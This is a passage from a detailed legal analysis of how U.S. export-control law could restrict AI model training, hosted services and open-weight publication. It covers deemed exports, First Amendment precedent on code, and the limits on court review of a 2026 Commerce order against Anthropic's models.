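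A letter of this kind restricts who may work on a model but doesn't stop the company from training it. The laboratory could limit access to the weights and code to employees who are citizens or green-card holders and give everyone else different work. A foreign engineer could still collect training data or keep the chips running, as long as the job revealed no controlled technology to her. But if the people who best understand the training code are foreign, the project might have to stop until they get licenses.

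ECRA does not require employers to hire only U.S. citizens, because its definition of "foreign person" also excludes green-card holders and refugees. Congress took part of that exclusion from a law against hiring discrimination, so an employer that rejected these people out of caution could violate that law.

Rozenshtein warned that controls on weights would eventually make it very hard for American developers to recruit abroad, threatening the country's lead in AI. A company could support this objection by citing the statute, which requires the President to "maintain the leadership of the United States" in science and technology. Commerce could respond by citing the next requirement on the list, to protect American advances by prohibiting unauthorized transfers to foreigners, including those inside the United States.

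### Help for weapons programs and foreign intelligence services

ECRA's second kind of control covers the activities of "United States persons" whether or not anything is exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) implemented it in section 744.6 of the EAR.

"United States person" includes citizens, American companies, and "any person in the United States." A Chinese citizen on a student visa in California is therefore a United States person when he does work that might help a foreign intelligence service, even though he is a foreign person when a laboratory shows him its model weights. The American subsidiary of a Beijing company is a United States person, and it is not a foreign person under ECRA.

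eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's online copy of section 744.6, lists the activities that a United States person may not support without a license:

- work on nuclear explosives, missiles or plants for chemical weapons precursors, in or by certain countries
- work on chemical or biological weapons "in or by any country or destination worldwide"
- military-intelligence organizations and uses in China, Russia, Venezuela and several other countries.

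"Support" includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist one of these activities. Renting out chips, training a model and answering a customer's questions are all services. A cloud company in Virginia therefore needs a license if it knows it is training a model for a Chinese military-intelligence unit, even if the weights never leave Virginia. BIS would review the license application under a presumption of denial.

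The rule on biological weapons can apply even when no foreign person or country is involved, because the rule's term "worldwide" ordinarily includes the United States. If a developer in Texas knew that a customer in Ohio was using its model to design such a weapon, it would need a license to keep serving that customer. BIS would have to deny the license if the service would make a material contribution to the weapon. This is the clearest case in which ECRA covers a service that one American provides to another. The rule adds little in practice, because criminal law already forbids knowingly helping someone make a biological weapon.

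#### A statute broader than the regulation

Since December 2022, ECRA's list has referred to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services," which covers ordinary armed forces as well as military intelligence. In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed using more of this power. Its proposed rule, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would have extended the restriction to Americans' support for military end users, military production and intelligence end users.

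As of August 2026, BIS had not extended section 744.6 beyond military intelligence. An American company that uses servers in Virginia to train a logistics model for an ordinary branch of the Chinese army may therefore fall outside the current rule. BIS could amend the rule without further notice.

#### Letters about activities

BIS can also inform a company by letter that it needs a license because an activity "could involve" one of these kinds of support. The company needs the license even if it knows of no weapons program. Congress expressly authorized such letters for work connected with the listed weapons, but not for work for foreign intelligence services. BIS's regulation allows them for both, so a company would have a better argument against a letter based only on work for intelligence services.

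Before Commerce's letter to Anthropic became public, Just Security described ECRA as allowing private notices about any activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick relied on other provisions. The weapons power would have let him restrict Anthropic's activities without calling them exports, but officials were apparently worried about hacking, which is not on the list of weapons.

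BIS has accepted a loose connection with weapons before. In October 2022, it told Americans that they needed a license to support advanced chip production in China because this "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. A lawyer could cite that decision to justify a similar letter about AI. But the 2022 restrictions concerned sending items to certain countries, moving them there or servicing them, so they are not a precedent for restricting work that Americans do for one another.

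### Training models for Chinese companies

On May 13, 2025, the day Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained how its existing controls could apply to training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may need a license when they help train a model for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China:

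- sending advanced chips to a data center that will do the training
- changing the use or user of chips already in a foreign data center so that they can do it
- providing support or services for the training, if the provider is a United States person.

Only the third applies to a data center in Virginia. BIS put no geographic limit on it, and a foreign engineer working in the United States also counts as a United States person.

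A customer's nationality alone does not trigger the requirement. BIS introduced the list by saying that a license may be necessary when there is "knowledge" that the model will have a military-intelligence use or user, or a use connected with weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a Chinese toy company rents 10,000 chips in Virginia to train a model that designs toys. The data center's operator knows the customer is Chinese but has no reason to expect a military use, so it needs no license. It would need one if the contract showed that a Chinese military-intelligence unit was paying for the work.

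The statement did not amend any regulation, and BIS called it an update to its advisory opinions. WilmerHale nevertheless warned in *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) that the guidance gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger license requirements, because they can no longer claim to be unaware of the risk.

That seems right about the general risk, but it would not settle a particular case. BIS determined that access to advanced chips "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses, but knowledge under the EAR requires more than a possibility. It requires certainty or awareness of a high probability. BIS would still need facts about the customer, such as its owners, its previous contracts or a refusal to explain the model's purpose.

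BIS also said it may add foreign parties to the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if they have broken no rule. This sanction needs less proof, but BIS cannot use it against an American data center because it cannot list U.S. persons.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 did not close this gap, because it covers what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "overseas data centers." Its threshold of about 760 H100s would apply to the toy company in Johor but not in Virginia. The government may prefer this, since American officials can inspect a data center and question its owner much more easily in Virginia. But the rule was meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and they can still use the largest supply of it, which is in the United States.

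### Conditions on a license the developer wants

When Commerce grants a license, it can impose "conditions or restrictions on United States persons." These conditions can cover conduct that Commerce has no direct power to regulate. The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China similarly ties case-by-case review to how an exporter supplies its American customers (Federal Register, 2026).

If Commerce required a developer to get a license before copying its model's weights to Frankfurt, it could condition the license on government tests of the model, better security at the developer's data center in Oregon, or background checks on staff with access to the weights. These conditions would all change what the developer does at home, but each is clearly connected to the risk of sending the weights abroad. A condition that the developer stop training its next model in Texas would be harder to defend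 because it would have little to do with that export.

The developer can avoid any license condition by giving up the license. A company that earns most of its money from Americans might do that. A company with foreign customers waiting, or foreign researchers who cannot work without permission, has a weaker bargaining position, and delay weakens it further. Congress wrote in the U.S. Code that Commerce should generally process applications within 30 days, but only as the "sense of Congress," which does not bind the agency.

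Officials can also obtain promises from companies without issuing a license. When Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026, the company agreed to give government testers access to certain future models before broad release. That promise covers releases to Americans, which Commerce had no clear authority to delay.

### Six cases

In this table, "U.S. staff" and "U.S. users" are people who are not foreign persons under ECRA. The answers describe what Commerce can require. A developer may not need a license today, because BIS has not used all of its powers.

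| Case | Provision | Can Commerce require a license? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with only U.S. staff | Definition of export, 50 U.S.C. 4801; U.S.-person controls, 15 CFR 744.6 | No, unless the developer knowingly supports a listed weapon or military-intelligence use | High |
| Training with foreign staff | Deemed exports, 50 U.S.C. 4801 | Yes, for showing them unpublished weights or source code; no, for the training itself | High for source code; fairly high for weights |
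| Training on U.S. servers for a foreign customer | 15 CFR 744.6 and the May 2025 statement | Yes, if the provider knows of a listed weapon or military-intelligence use; otherwise only for sending the weights abroad | High for known military intelligence; moderate for the rest |
| Service to U.S. users only | 15 CFR 744.6 | No, unless the provider knows it is helping with a listed weapon or military-intelligence use | High |
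| Service to foreign users | Definitions of export and release, 15 CFR 734.13 and 734.15 | Probably not for ordinary use; possibly for particular answers | Moderate; Commerce took the opposite view in June 2026 |
| Copying weights to an overseas data center | Definition of export, 50 U.S.C. 4801 | Yes | Very high |

The Act most clearly covers copying model weights abroad, because a file that leaves the country is an export under any reading of it. But most such copies need no license today, so Commerce would have to write a new rule or send a letter to stop one.

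The most disputed case is service to foreign users, including foreigners who live in the United States. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce had no authority to keep these residents from using Anthropic's models if using a model does not release its technology. The server's location makes no difference for these residents, since neither the model nor its answers leave the country.

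Companies usually fit several rows at once. A developer might train with foreign staff in San Francisco, serve Americans and foreigners from Oregon, and keep a copy of its weights in Frankfurt. Commerce could restrict the foreign staff and the copy, but not the American customers. The developer might still change its whole business to avoid running two separate systems.

### Could training itself count as support for weapons?

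The best argument for a broad reading relies on the weapons provisions. ECRA requires a license for "other activities that may support" the design, development, production or use of the listed weapons. The requirement applies to United States persons "wherever located," and Congress did not say the activity must involve an export. A government lawyer could argue that training a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen "may support" biological weapons, no matter who the developer's customers are.

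The statute does not require the developer to know of a weapons program. BIS added that condition by regulation and can remove it by sending the developer a letter. The government could also argue that waiting for an export would defeat the Act's purpose, because a thief can copy the weights abroad in minutes. On this view, a letter requiring a developer to get a license before training or releasing such a model would merely apply the Act's words to a new danger.

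The Act's open-ended definition of "export" and the Secretary's power to take other necessary actions give the government weaker support. Neither provision suggests that Congress wanted to require licenses for work that Americans do only for other Americans.

The best argument against the broad reading is that it has no obvious limit. Chemistry courses, laboratory equipment and search engines may all support weapons in the same loose sense, so if the possibility of misuse were enough, Commerce could require a license to teach chemistry in the United States. Congress limited the President's authority to activities "relating to specific" weapons and foreign services, which suggests that officials must identify something more definite than a general ability to support weapons.

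The rule for deciding applications supports the same conclusion. The Secretary must refuse a license if the activity would make a material contribution to a listed weapon. That makes sense when an engineer wants to help a foreign missile program, but much less sense when a developer wants to train a model that millions of people use for ordinary work. If training the model were a material contribution, Commerce would have to forbid it. The government could argue that good safeguards would prevent any material contribution, so Commerce could approve the training if the developer adopted them. That reading is possible, but it would turn a short provision about weapons into a general system for approving AI models.

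The narrow reading also fits the rest of the Act better. Congress excluded domestic sales from the definition of an in-country transfer and dropped the 1979 Act's language on transfers within the United States. It would be strange if Commerce could require a license to create a model but not for one Texan to sell it to another. Courts have also required clear wording from Congress before letting an agency claim control over a major part of the economy.

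Commerce would have a better case against a model that a company had trained specially to design pathogens, had found to give beginners substantial help, and planned to release without safeguards. Officials could point to specific facts and a specific weapon. The same argument would be very weak for a general chatbot, or for a model whose main danger was hacking.

Other laws do not clearly cover domestic training and deployment either. The Harvard essay considered IEEPA and an executive order on technology from foreign adversaries. IEEPA covers property in which a foreign national has an interest, and the order was designed for imports, so neither suits a model that Americans train for other Americans. Rozenshtein concluded that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process.

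### How an order about foreigners can shut down a service for Americans

The Commerce Department can cause Americans to lose access to a model without having any power over how they use it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic switched off two models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign.

This effect depends on the provider's records. A hosted service typically has a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which shows whether someone in Boston is a citizen, a green-card holder or a French student.

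Identity checks would let a provider keep most of its American service running. It could ask individuals for a U.S. passport or a green card and restore their access as they passed. Business customers would be harder to check because an American company is not a foreign person but its employees may be, so the company would have to control which of them used the account. Defense contractors already do this for export-controlled technical data, but a small company that uses a chatbot to write advertisements probably has no such system.

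Even a good check would leave some risk. Suppose a provider has a million users in the United States, of whom 50,000 are foreign persons, and its check wrongly admits 1 percent of the foreigners and wrongly rejects 2 percent of everyone else:

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 foreign persons admitted

950,000 × 0.02 = 19,000 eligible users rejected

If a court found one violation for each of the 500, the maximum civil penalty would be about $187 million (500 × $374,474), and an honest mistake would not be a complete defense. Before it reopened, a provider would therefore want Commerce to approve its method of checking. Commerce could do that by writing the method into a license, which would give officials a say in how the provider identifies its American customers.

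Checks also cause problems when there is no emergency. A provider that collects passports has to protect them from thieves, and some people have good reasons not to give their names to an AI company. Many eligible Americans have no passport. A provider could reduce these problems by checking only the users who want its most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking tools, and leaving the ordinary service open. That would help if Commerce restricted only those abilities, but not if it restricted the whole model, as it did in June.

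If providers could reliably tell Americans from foreigners, an order like the June one would do much less damage inside the United States. Officials might then issue such orders more readily, because fewer American voters and businesses would lose a service they depend on. Foreign customers would bear more of the harm and have less reason to rely on an American model they could suddenly lose.

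## Can export law stop the publication of model weights?

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Unlike a company that sells access to a hosted model, which can check its customers' nationality, the developer cannot tell whether the people downloading the weights are American or foreign, or stop them from passing the file on. The current EAR does not require a license to publish weights. BIS could write a rule within days that requires one, but courts might find that the rule violated the First Amendment's protection of speech.

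### What counts as "published"

BIS's *Part 734* excludes published information and software from the EAR. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Posting a file on a website open to the public meets this definition.

The exclusion normally applies even to items on the Commerce Control List. A developer could therefore post weights publicly even if it would need a license to email them privately to Shanghai. When BIS controlled weights under ECCN 4E091 in 2025, it also excluded published weights from that entry.

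Some releases that developers call "open" may not qualify as published. A license restricts dissemination if it forbids users to share the weights, but not if it only requires them to credit the developer. A developer that approves each download by hand may also struggle to show that it made the weights available to the public.

BIS warns in its encryption guidance that a product is not publicly available merely because it incorporates open-source code. By the same reasoning, if a company fine-tunes an open model and does not publish the new weights, those weights remain subject to the EAR.

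Section 734.7 does not specify who must do the publishing. If a thief posts a closed model's weights, the weights seem to count as published on a literal reading, and other people could then send them abroad without a license. The thief could still be liable for any unlicensed export made before posting them.

### Is a popular hosted model published?

The Harvard Law Review essay suggested that section 734.7 gave Anthropic "a plausible out" in June 2026 because the section exempts widely disseminated software. The regulation's wording is less favorable to Anthropic, because customers could use its widely available service but never received the model and could not pass it on. BIS treats a free phone app as publicly available when people can download it, and nobody could download Fable. The argument is weaker still for Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

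Anthropic could use the exclusion more effectively against Commerce's theory. Commerce maintained that access to Fable released the model. If so, Anthropic had released it to everyone who signed up, and the model was arguably published. Commerce would reply that users still could not pass the model on. That is a good answer under section 734.7, but in giving it Commerce would come close to admitting that users never had the model, which would undermine its claim that access was a release.

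### Exceptions for encryption and gun files

BIS has made two exceptions for published files that machines can run. The older one, for encryption software, now has little effect on open-source developers because BIS excludes publicly available encryption source code from the EAR and requires notice only for "non-standard cryptography." Published object code is also excluded if its source code meets the same conditions.

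Under the other exception, a file for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, remains subject to the EAR if someone posts it online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. BIS added this exception in January 2020; the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) had only the one for encryption.

The gun exception is the closest precedent for a rule on weights. It lets people publish a book about gunsmithing and covers only files that a machine can use directly. BIS could leave research papers uncontrolled and cover only weights that are ready to run.

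### How quickly could BIS change the rule?

BIS wrote the publication exclusion and can amend it, like the rest of the EAR, without advance notice. It would probably add a paragraph to section 734.7 that keeps certain weights under the EAR after publication. It would also need a license requirement and a provision that treats posting the weights as an export, as it already does for some encryption software. The hardest part would be defining which weights the rule covers.

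An is-informed letter would be faster but legally weaker. Unpublished weights are subject to the EAR, so BIS can require a license before a developer sends them abroad. But the developer could argue that the regulation lists public posting as an example of how technology stops being subject to the EAR, and that a letter cannot amend a regulation. Few developers would want to test this argument at the risk of criminal penalties.

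Another obstacle is that ECRA exempts "informational materials," such as publications, films and CD-ROMs. Congress borrowed this exemption from IEEPA, but the Harvard essay overlooks that and describes it as a limit that the EAR lack. Legion LegalTech, the startup that sued over the June 2026 order, argued that the exemption covered Anthropic's models.

The argument fits downloadable weights better than a hosted service, because the customer receives something. However, IEEPA's exemption does not cover materials controlled under the national security provisions of the 1979 Act. Congress has since repealed most of that Act, so a court would have to decide whether that exclusion also applies to controls under ECRA.

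The Trump administration has shown little interest in restricting American open models. In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the government opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A year later, the government left open-weight models out of its AI risk review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes the omission partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association.

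### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, the government required licenses to export strong encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Three Americans challenged the restrictions in court.

**Bernstein v. Department of Justice** arose when the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a license to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle, including its source code. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) because officials had almost unlimited discretion, some applications had no firm deadline, and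 applicants could not get a denial reviewed in court.

The panel called its holding narrow and did not decide that all software is speech. Four months later, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the opinion, so it binds no court. The government then relaxed its rules, and a judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement.

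**Junger v. Daley.** Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but needed a license for programs in electronic form. The district court ruled for the government because it considered the code mainly functional. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

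The Sixth Circuit also said that courts should consider what code does and apply intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the government must show that a restriction furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The government had just changed the encryption rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they passed. Junger remains binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

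**Karn v. Department of State.** Engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a book that printed encryption source code. The department let him export the book but required a license for a disk containing the same code. In 1996, a federal judge in Washington, D.C. upheld this decision. He assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was regulating the disk because of its function and that the restriction met intermediate scrutiny. The appeals court sent the case back to the district court in 1997, after encryption controls had moved to the Commerce Department, and the case ended without an appellate ruling on the First Amendment.

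In January 2000, the government began allowing people to post open-source encryption code if they sent officials a copy or its web address. It did so partly to take account of "the 'open source' approach to software development" (Federal Register, 2000). This change ended most of the dispute before the higher courts had settled it. A note to the EAR still contains the distinction that Karn challenged. It excludes printed encryption source code but treats electronic copies differently.

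### The litigation over gun files

In May 2013, the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The State Department told it to remove them while officials decided whether it needed a license. The company complied, but people had reportedly downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for permission to publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 by two votes to one. The majority compared the possible harms without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that waiting would harm the company only temporarily, whereas files posted in the meantime would stay online essentially forever. The dissenting judge thought the government had imposed a prior restraint.

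The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. Washington and other states sued, and a judge set aside the government's action in 2019 because officials had not followed the required procedures. The government then moved many firearms from the State Department's control list to Commerce's, and BIS wrote its exception for gun files. States challenged this transfer too, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that Congress had barred courts from hearing their claims. The exception was still in the EAR in August 2026. None of these federal rulings decided whether BIS may require a license to post the files.

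### Are weights speech?

Supporters of open models often overstate what these cases decided. Bernstein is no longer precedent, and the Sixth Circuit chose intermediate scrutiny. Yet *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, says that courts have consistently protected code as speech and that any prior restraint on it faces strict scrutiny, the hardest test for the government to pass. All three cases also concerned source code, which people can read.

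That difference is central to Rozenshtein's argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He says that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. A researcher who opens a file of weights sees billions of numbers and can learn very little by reading them.

The First Amendment protects a digital recording of a symphony even though nobody can read the file, so being unreadable is not enough to deny model weights protection. The better distinction between the two is that a recording reproduces something a person composed, while a model produces text that nobody wrote in advance. But researchers study, modify and build on one another's weights, so sharing them is a normal part of scientific discussion.

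An essay in Lawfare makes a broader case for protection, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity, so courts should treat them as "pure speech" and apply strict scrutiny. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, compares developers' choices about training data and model behavior to the editorial choices that the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media companies. He adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. These arguments are more convincing for a model trained to express a point of view than for one trained to find flaws in software.

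The government does not have to prove that weights contain no expression. Another essay in Lawfare argues that a law may restrict weights because of the dangerous things they enable, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. In 2001, for example, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did.

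A court would probably treat weights similarly, assuming they have some First Amendment protection and applying intermediate scrutiny. The outcome would depend on how BIS wrote the rule. A control on models that had shown a specific ability to help with pathogens would be easier to defend than one on every model above a computing threshold, which would include many harmless ones. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

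Open models from other countries also weaken the government's case. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on communications policy, warned in 2024 that the risks of open weights would persist if other capable countries did not restrict them too. If people can already download an equally dangerous Chinese model, the government will have difficulty showing that stopping an American developer from publishing achieves much.

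### Licensing before publication

Prior restraints are especially hard to justify under the First Amendment, even when the government could lawfully punish the same speech afterwards. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

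The Supreme Court set out the standard protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop the film, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule quickly. The Court later held that content-neutral permit systems need fewer safeguards, but they still need clear standards and access to a court.

Ordinary export licensing falls well short of the *Freedman* standard. The 30-day target for decisions is not binding, the applicant must prove that it deserves a license under a presumption of denial, and ECRA exempts licensing decisions from the usual law on judicial review. The Ninth Circuit panel criticized similar features in *Bernstein*.

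A system for weights that met the *Freedman* standard might require a developer to notify BIS 30 days before posting a covered model. BIS would then have to clear the model or ask a judge to block it, and the developer could publish if BIS did neither in time. Officials could show the judge secret evidence privately. The government would have somewhat less freedom to act, but the system would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech. The government would also avoid having to win the argument over whether weights are speech during an emergency.

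A thirty-day wait is tolerable for a planned release, since developers spend months preparing one. The delay would matter more to a small research group whose results might soon be out of date, so BIS would need to define "covered model" narrowly.

### Why timing decides so much

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second:

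8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

People in dozens of countries could have complete copies of a model's weights on the day of release. BIS could order American websites to remove the weights, which would make them harder for casual users to find. It could not recall copies already on foreign servers, and people could keep sharing those without using an American website. The developer could not fix a dangerous flaw in those copies either, because each owner decides whether to install an update.

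In 1979, the U.S. government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, which meant the court order could no longer keep it secret.

Officials are therefore under pressure to act before release, when they know least about how people will use a model. A developer that tests its models with the government gives officials time to object, but a university laboratory or a startup can post its weights without telling anyone.

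### Where a control could still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For American models, the obvious chokepoint is the period before release. Until the developer posts the weights, BIS can use its existing powers over private transfers to foreigners. Using those powers raises fewer First Amendment problems than banning publication.

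BIS could try to require American developers to limit downloads to verified Americans. Just Security warns that such identity checks would destroy the core of open access and do little to prevent misuse inside the United States. A single verified user could also defeat the checks by posting the weights anonymously.

Foreign open-weight models are harder to restrict. In 2026, some administration officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. But an American who downloads a model from China is importing it, and ECRA does not cover imports. The executive order on technology from foreign adversaries was designed for imports and would be more suitable.

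BIS could try to restrict publication indirectly, through its foreign direct product rules. In 2025, it claimed jurisdiction over some unpublished weights trained abroad on American chips. If it revived that rule and extended it to published weights, a Chinese laboratory that posted such a model without a US license would violate the EAR. The United States probably could not punish the laboratory's staff in China. But ECRA forbids people to store or use an item knowing that a violation has occurred, so American companies running the model could be liable.

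Barring Americans from using model weights published abroad would turn an export law into a domestic ban on a foreign publication. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from them. In 1965, the Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American company could rely on that case if it persuaded a court that weights are protected information.

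Controls on computing power avoid most of these arguments because chips are not speech. A foreign laboratory needs a large cluster to train a leading model, and BIS can restrict chips sent to the laboratory or to an overseas data center that plans to serve it. These controls also limit how many copies of a downloaded model a foreign government or criminal group can run at once. They are much less useful against a small model that runs on a laptop, and they must take effect long before a model's release to impede its training. A chip rule issued on the day a Chinese laboratory posts its weights is too late to affect that model's training, though it can slow the next model.

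## Who can overturn or restrain a sudden control?

A company that receives an is-informed letter must obey it before any court has checked whether it is lawful. The company can sue, but Congress has made such suits very hard to win. It can also appeal within BIS or ask members of Congress to press its case. These remedies usually take longer than the 18 days that Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

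### What courts can still review

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision if the agency misread its statute, skipped a required step, or acted without enough evidence or a reasonable explanation. But 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts nearly everything Commerce does under ECRA from this review.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), they assume that Congress did not mean to block such claims unless it clearly said so. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, applies that rule to ECRA.

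A company can also claim that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Even when Congress bars review of actions taken under a statute, courts can still review actions that fall completely outside it, according to a Lawfare essay about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Courts accept this argument only in extreme cases.

In theory, a company could ignore the order and, if the government tried to punish it, argue that the order was invalid. Few would take that risk, because executives could go to prison if the argument failed.

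### Why Changji Esquel lost

Changji Esquel operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the US government says Uyghurs and other minorities face forced labor. Commerce put the company on the Entity List in July 2020, saying it used such labor. Changji denied this, sued, and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have suspended the listing while the case continued.

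The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company in July 2022. Writing for all three judges, Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, said that an ultra vires claim must meet three conditions:

- Congress blocked ordinary review only by implication, not in express words.
- The company has no other way to get its claim reviewed.
- The agency "plainly acts in excess of its delegated powers" and violates a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory.

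The judges decided the case on the last condition, which requires an error so extreme that the agency had practically no authority to act. An ordinary misreading of the statute does not meet it.

The court rejected Changji's reasonable argument that the statute did not let Commerce list a company for forced labor. Congress told Commerce to list foreign persons who threaten the United States under a policy concerned with weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure, and human rights appear in a different paragraph. But the court said that Congress had also let the Secretary take any other necessary action that no law prohibits, and that no provision prohibited listing human rights abusers. It added that judges owe the executive branch extra deference on national security and foreign policy.

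The company also accused Commerce of violating its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The court doubted that violating a regulation could support an ultra vires claim, because such claims enforce limits set by Congress. The judges said that even if it could, they would not examine whether Commerce had enough evidence.

FedEx had lost a similar appeal 11 days earlier. According to the trial court's decision, *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (D.D.C. 2020), FedEx sued in June 2019, claiming that the EAR exceeded ECRA and denied it due process. The company objected to being liable for packages whose contents it did not know.

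According to Dong, neither company could identify a specific statutory command that Commerce had broken. Dong thinks a challenge to the Trump administration's demand for a share of chip sales would have a better chance of succeeding, because Congress said that "no fee may be charged" in connection with a license application.

The Supreme Court has since endorsed the same narrow approach. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), it called an ultra vires claim a "Hail Mary pass," a desperate long throw in American football, repeating a comparison the D.C. Circuit had used against Changji.

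### How the June letter would fare

Some of the best objections to the June letter are weak under this standard. Lawyers pointed out that BIS defines a "release" as something that reveals technology, and that section 744.22 concerns particular countries. Both points depend on BIS's own regulations, so a judge following *Changji Esquel* might refuse to consider them.

A challenger has a stronger argument under section 4817, because Congress required public comment in that section and Commerce restricted the models without asking for any. The government could answer that the comments could come later, or that the letter was valid under section 744.22 alone. *Changji Esquel* would support the second argument, because the court let Commerce rely on a general power when a more specific one did not fit.

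Anthropic could also have argued that Congress gave Commerce power over exports, and that using a model on a server in Oregon is not an export. That is probably the better reading of the law. But Congress never specifically prohibited Commerce from treating remote access as an export, so a judge could think Commerce had misread the statute and still rule for Commerce.

ECRA specifically prohibits blocking informational materials. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, notes that courts relied on the equivalent exemption in IEEPA to stop the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. Those courts could apply the APA. Without it, a judge reviewing the June letter would have to find it plain that a hosted model is informational material, which is far from settled.

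The *Changji Esquel* standard does not apply to constitutional claims. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce denied it due process by forcing a product off the market without advance notice or a hearing. The government would have replied that it can act first in an emergency and hear objections afterwards, and that Anthropic could apply for a license.

Anthropic could also have claimed that the order was retaliation for its refusal to drop limits on military use. A federal judge has already found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment and denied it due process. To win the same claim against the June letter, Anthropic would have had to prove that the same dispute motivated it, and the government could have pointed to Amazon's warning. The judge in the Pentagon case also found the blacklisting arbitrary, but section 4821 removes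 that ground for review of export controls.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, 11 days after the order. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), some of the San Jose startup's developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company wanted the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime.

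Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the APA allow, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no export classification covered access to a hosted model, that the models were informational materials, and that Congress had never clearly authorized such an order.

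Section 4821 was an obvious obstacle to the APA claim. Legion could have argued that the section covers only functions under ECRA, and so does not cover an order outside ECRA. But the D.C. Circuit had refused to apply ordinary APA standards to Changji's claims, and its decisions bind trial judges in Washington. Legion could probably have sued in California, where D.C. Circuit decisions are not binding.

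To sue, Legion had to show that the government had caused its loss, but Commerce had sent Legion nothing and had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion alleged in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and was only obeying the government under threat of penalties. The Canadian developers made it easier to show that the government was responsible, because the order covered them directly.

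#### Why Anthropic did not sue

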